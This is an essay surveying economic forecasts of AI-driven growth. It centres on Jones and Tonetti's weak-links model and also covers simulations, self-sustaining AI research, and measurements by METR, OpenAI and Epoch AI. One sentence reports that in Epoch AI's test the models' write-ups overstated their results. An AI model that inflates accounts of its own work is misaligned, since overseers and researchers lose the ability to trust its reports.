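
### Forecasts that extend the past

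Other economists assume that AI will do roughly what earlier technologies did. Aghion and Bunel, who also use Acemoglu's formula, estimate from past technological revolutions that AI will add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London extends recent trends in software and related investment, according to *Distinguished Visiting Speaker AI as an Innovation*, MS2Discovery's announcement of a talk. His central estimate is up to 1 point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe. These estimates are only as reliable as the comparison with the past, which AI optimists reject.

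Most people who have thought about the question expect AI to repeat the past pattern or fall a little short of it. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group, including AI company employees, expected US GDP to grow 2.5% a year, compared with a usual medium-run forecast of 2.0%.

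### How Jones and Tonetti explain the past

Jones and Tonetti ask why earlier automation produced steady growth and what the same process would do with AI. In their model, making anything requires many tasks, and either a person or a machine can do each one. The tasks are weak links, meaning every product needs all of them and the scarcest ones limit output. Jones's example is the iPhone, which needs design, manufacturing, marketing, shops and customer service. Apple would gain little from perfect design if nobody could make the phone. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, so doing more of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another.

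A company gives a task to a machine once the machine is the cheaper way to do it. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and packs 60 boxes, which costs 50 cents a box. A machine that rents for $40 an hour and packs 50 boxes costs 80 cents a box, so the company keeps the worker. When a better machine packs 80 boxes an hour at the same rent, it also costs 50 cents a box, so the company can switch but saves nothing yet. Once machines pack 160 boxes an hour, they cost 25 cents a box, while a worker would still pack about 60 an hour at about 50 cents each.

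Automation therefore raises TFP by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. Jones and Tonetti write TFP growth as:

baseline growth + capital's share of income × (how fast machines improve − how fast people improve)

Baseline growth is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus growth from any other progress, such as better-run companies. Jones and Tonetti estimate it using one assumption and one unusual measurement.

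They assume that the tasks machines take over use at least as much labor, on average, as the tasks people keep. This fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people tends to be easy for machines, and the reverse. Long calculations take people a lot of time, and computers took them over early. Walking and seeing come easily to people but are still hard for machines.

They also need to know how many tasks machines did in each decade, which no statistical agency records. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches sources and writes reports, to list 100 or more essential tasks for each industry and then judge what fraction of each task machines did in each decade. They averaged the answers. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people were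 still doing.

The estimate of baseline growth then takes three steps:

1. Official data imply that the effective contribution of an hour of labor grew 2.3% a year between 1950 and 2023.
2. Part of that happened because workers crowded into fewer tasks as machines took over the rest, which gave each remaining task more labor. With an elasticity of 0.3, this effect is 1.7% divided by 0.7, or about 2.4%.
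3. Subtracting 2.4 from 2.3 leaves −0.1% a year for people getting better at their tasks and for all other progress.

On these numbers, practically all TFP growth came from machines. They improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people did, and capital received about 35% of income, which gives 0.35 × 3.6 − 0.1, or about 1.2% a year. The official data already remove the effect of more schooling, which helps explain why people hardly improved. Jones and Tonetti suggest that a college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays today than in 1950.

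### What if automation had stopped in 1950?

Jones and Tonetti then imagine that companies gave no new tasks to machines after 1950, while machines kept improving at the historical rate on the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income, which was actually 42% in 2023, would have dropped almost to zero. Further improvements in those machines would have made little difference to output.

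In this scenario the country loses at least 87% of its TFP growth between 1950 and 2023. TFP actually grew 1.2% a year, reaching about 2.4 times its 1950 level. With automation frozen, it would have risen only about 12%.

| Sector | Human tasks that machines took over each year | Machines improved faster than people by at least (points a year) | Minimum share of TFP growth lost by freezing automation |
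|---|---|---|---|
| All private business, frozen in 1950 | 1.7% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture, frozen in 1950 | 2.0% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Motor vehicles, frozen in 1987 | 2.4% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail, frozen in 1987 | 1.6% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software, frozen in 1987 | 3.2% | 3.8 | 50% |
| Computers and electronics, frozen in 1987 | 4.2% | 9.5 | 20% |

Private business as a whole loses more than the four industries frozen in 1987, mainly because its losses start building up in 1950, 37 years earlier. Agriculture's losses also start in 1950 but are much smaller, because capital earns a larger share of farm income, so that share does not fall as close to zero, and because farm machines had a smaller lead over people.

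On this account, growth came mostly from giving more tasks to fast-improving machines, and much less from improving machines on the same tasks. This is close to Gordon's view that computers brought one large change in how people work, and it fits the fall in computers' share of income since 2000. It also implies that falling AI prices alone won't sustain growth, because the gains will shrink if AI only does the same jobs more cheaply.

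The 87% estimate is fragile, however. In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti warned that using ChatGPT to measure automation was the key "weak link" in their results. In that version, machines improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people, and freezing automation removed essentially all TFP growth. In the March version, the gap is at least 3 points and freezing automation removes 87% of TFP growth.

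The March paper tests a harsher case, in which the true rate of automation is half what ChatGPT reported. The data then show only that machines improved at least 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, and Jones and Tonetti don't say how much growth freezing automation would remove in that case. The elasticity matters less, since freezing automation still removes at least 57% of TFP growth when the elasticity is 0.1 instead of 0.3. The direction of the result is believable because farms and factories did hand tasks to machines, but its size depends heavily on ChatGPT's judgment of how people worked in the 1950s.

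### Two simulations of the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Research produces ideas, which improve machines quickly and people slowly. It also uses up goods and services, so when automation raises output, more is available for research, which improves machines and leads to more automation. They simulate two futures, one in which machines improve at their past average rate and one in which all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

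| | AI continues the past | The whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income | 13% above the 2% trend in 2060 | Without limit by about 2060 |

Growth speeds up in both cases. If AI continues the past pattern, the speedup is too slow for most people alive today to notice. The fast case assumes that machines can eventually do every task, or that the share they can't do shrinks toward zero. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth in the far future falls back toward 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In the slow simulation, this limit makes no visible difference for 75 years.

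Jones has since revised the figures, and in his May 2026 talk the fast case, which he calls "Moore's Law everywhere", reaches 13% growth by 2040. He and Tonetti regard the two cases as extremes and expect a mixture. The fast simulation begins with growth of 4.2%, about double the actual US rate, so the economy has not been on that path, and any such acceleration would have to start later than in the simulation.

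Growth eventually accelerates without limit if a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ is above 1, and settles at a steady rate if it is below 1. Φ is roughly a sum divided by GDP growth. The sum is the rate at which people improve, plus the automation rate divided by one minus the elasticity.

- If AI continues the past: (0.5 + 1.7/0.7) ÷ 3 ≈ 1
- If the economy behaves like the computer industry: (0.5 + 4/0.7) ÷ 3 ≈ 2

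Their more exact figure for the first case is 0.95, just short of the threshold of 1. That still implies that growth eventually reaches 19% a year, but only after centuries. Small changes this close to 1 have a large effect on long-run growth, which would be 9% a year at 0.90. Raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5, the value Jones used with Korinek six months later, gives about 1.3 by the rough formula, which is above the threshold, so growth explodes.

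Some simulations produce much faster growth. In *Forecasts of AI Growth Extended* (2025), Korinek and Suh found that if AI automated all work within 20 years, growth would rise to about 18% a year and wages would fall by about 85%. Their simulation does not show how likely such rapid automation is.

### When AI does the research

The economy could grow faster than either simulation allows if AI also does research, because new ideas are the source of long-run growth in Jones's theory. Korinek and colleagues include this effect in their scenarios and find it surprisingly small, raising labor productivity by well under 1% by 2030 even in the extreme scenario. Research still needs physical work, such as building equipment and running experiments, and new ideas add only slowly to the existing stock. They say the estimate is probably a lower bound, because their model ends in 2030 and leaves out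 some of the feedback between research and automation.

Research on AI itself may be different, since much of it happens on computers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks when AI progress could keep speeding up by itself, with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. He argues that two things have to improve fast enough:

- Capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Without progress here, the tasks that only people can do hold everything up.
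- Efficiency, the amount of research AI produces per unit of computing. Without progress here, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and each task gets less.

For each, Tadepalli estimates how many times it doubles when total research effort doubles. Both numbers have to be above 1. He measures capability with METR's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has doubled every four to seven months.

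His estimate is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so capability is probably growing fast enough, while efficiency is right at the threshold. Both estimates are very uncertain, and progress became self-sustaining in 49% of his simulations. That share was 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

The 49% figure covers only the supply of thinking, so it should not reassure either side. Tadepalli leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments and training new models, and a shortage of chips could stop the loop even if AI could do all the thinking.

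### How far this has gone

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. In the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

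METR had anticipated this. Anthropic had argued in February that the risk from AI automating its research was low, partly on the basis of a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and objected that the survey was small, that people are poor judges of how much AI helps their own work, and that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could do all of it.

OpenAI's figures are less dramatic. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published in November, estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The weak-links view predicts uneven results like these, because the code still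 needs people however well the agents monitor training.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October, Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars of experiments. The models' write-ups overstated their results.

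These findings suggest that AI already speeds up AI research considerably, mostly by doing well-defined work, while people still supply most of the new ideas. That is enough to make AI improve faster, but AI cannot yet keep improving itself without people.

Faster AI research raises a country's growth only if it leads companies to automate more tasks. If it doubled the rate of automation across the economy, from 1.7% to 3.4% a year, Jones and Tonetti's Φ would rise to about 1.8, far above the threshold. But METR measured the speedup on well-specified tasks, and a lot of paid work isn't well specified.

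Some gains from AI research might not appear in GDP. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) raises the possibility that AI will speed up work on cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's. Extra years of healthy life could matter more to people than a higher growth rate.

### Do the weak links hold?

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept their account of the past but deny that it applies to AI. The most direct criticism is in a blog post, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). In the model, a low elasticity between human and machine tasks slows growth because some essential tasks depend on people, who improve slowly. The post argues that this elasticity stops mattering once machines can do all the essential tasks. It predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

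The reasoning is correct, and Jones and Tonetti's own model gives explosive growth once machines do everything. The disagreement is about when that will happen. Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that people will probably keep for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. The blogger expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth depends on, because robots will by then be able to do general physical work. The blogger also thinks AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another, and that Jones and Tonetti's data end too early to show it.

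Jones's main reply is that automation has always taken longer than the technology led people to expect. Driverless cars completed a desert race organized by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in 2005, but more than 20 years later people still do most of the driving. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job. Jones makes the same point about research, where computers invert matrices quickly but people still decide which ones to invert.

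These examples are good evidence about narrow systems, which could only drive or only read scans, but weaker evidence about a system that could also learn the rest of a radiologist's job. On the other side, Bayesian Investor's evidence that software can overcome the limits of robot hands is mainly two research projects, which is thin support for robots doing kindergarten work by 2030.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) suggests several changes to the model:

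- Companies will aim research at the weak links, because that is where the money is. In the model, each new idea improves machines on all tasks alike.
- AI ideas could speed up the search for more AI ideas. The model has only one kind of idea.
- AI may act as a digital worker, whose numbers grow with investment instead of with the population.
- People and AI may do the hardest tasks together. In the model, a better computer does nothing for a task that a person does.

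The point about digital workers probably changes less than it seems to. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine can already replace a person completely within a task, so a digital worker is just a machine that can do more tasks. Companies have also had good reason for 70 years to aim research at weak links by automating whatever was most expensive, and the historical rate of 1.7% already includes those efforts.

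The point about people and AI working together is stronger. If AI helped nurses, electricians and teachers improve by 1.5% a year instead of 0.5%, Φ would rise from about 1 to 1.3 even if machines took over no more tasks. The essay does not estimate the size of this effect, but the customer-support study, in which new agents gained most, suggests it is real.

### Energy, land and rules

Output would still have limits even if machines could do every task. Conversable Economist lists land and natural resources, which AI cannot create, and organizational and political change, which takes time. Bayesian Investor agrees that energy will hold back growth after 2030.

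At 30% growth a year, output rises tenfold in under nine years. Unless each dollar of output took much less energy, the country would need nearly ten times as much energy. Power plants, transmission lines and mines all take years to build. Robots could speed up construction, but they couldn't shorten the time it takes for concrete to set or for courts to hear objections. These limits make growth of 30% a year by 2040 hard to believe. They don't rule out lasting growth of 5% or 10%, which would be far above the long-run US average of about 2% a year per person.

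Rules could also keep people in jobs that machines can do. A law may require a licensed doctor to sign a prescription or a lawyer to take responsibility for a court filing. The law makes such tasks weak links, and they can stay that way as long as voters want. A country that protected many of them might grow more slowly than one that protected few, and it would then face pressure to relax its rules.

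### Evidence that would shift each side

Measures of automation will not settle the argument soon. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, people still did about 19% of tasks in US private business in 2023. They would do about 17% in 2030 if automation continued at its past rate, and about 14% if it sped up to the computer industry's rate. Jones and Tonetti's method relies on ChatGPT's judgment, so it could easily miss a three-point difference.

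Labor's share of income is easier to observe. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, it falls from 60% to 45% by 2030, with nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed. If it were still near 60% in the early 2030s while companies used AI for most office work, the weak-links argument would be much stronger, because most income would still be going to people doing scarce human tasks. A fall of several percentage points in a few years would support the optimists' view. Almost all the difference between the scenarios comes after 2027, so the small changes in the 2026 figures are consistent with all of them.

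Acemoglu's forecast would be in doubt if companies used AI profitably for work that makes up much more than 4.6% of GDP, the share his inputs imply. Frey's would be in doubt if companies stopped checking most of AI's output and errors did not rise. The test of Bayesian Investor's prediction of 30% growth by 2040 is whether robots can do ordinary paid work in unfamiliar homes and building sites more cheaply than people by about 2030. If robots are still confined to warehouses and demonstrations a few years after that, the prediction fails.

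The most useful evidence on AI research would be how quickly leading models become more efficient at a fixed set of research tasks. Tadepalli finds that this rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress can sustain itself, more than all the other factors combined, and existing estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. The companies that build the models are in the best position to measure it.
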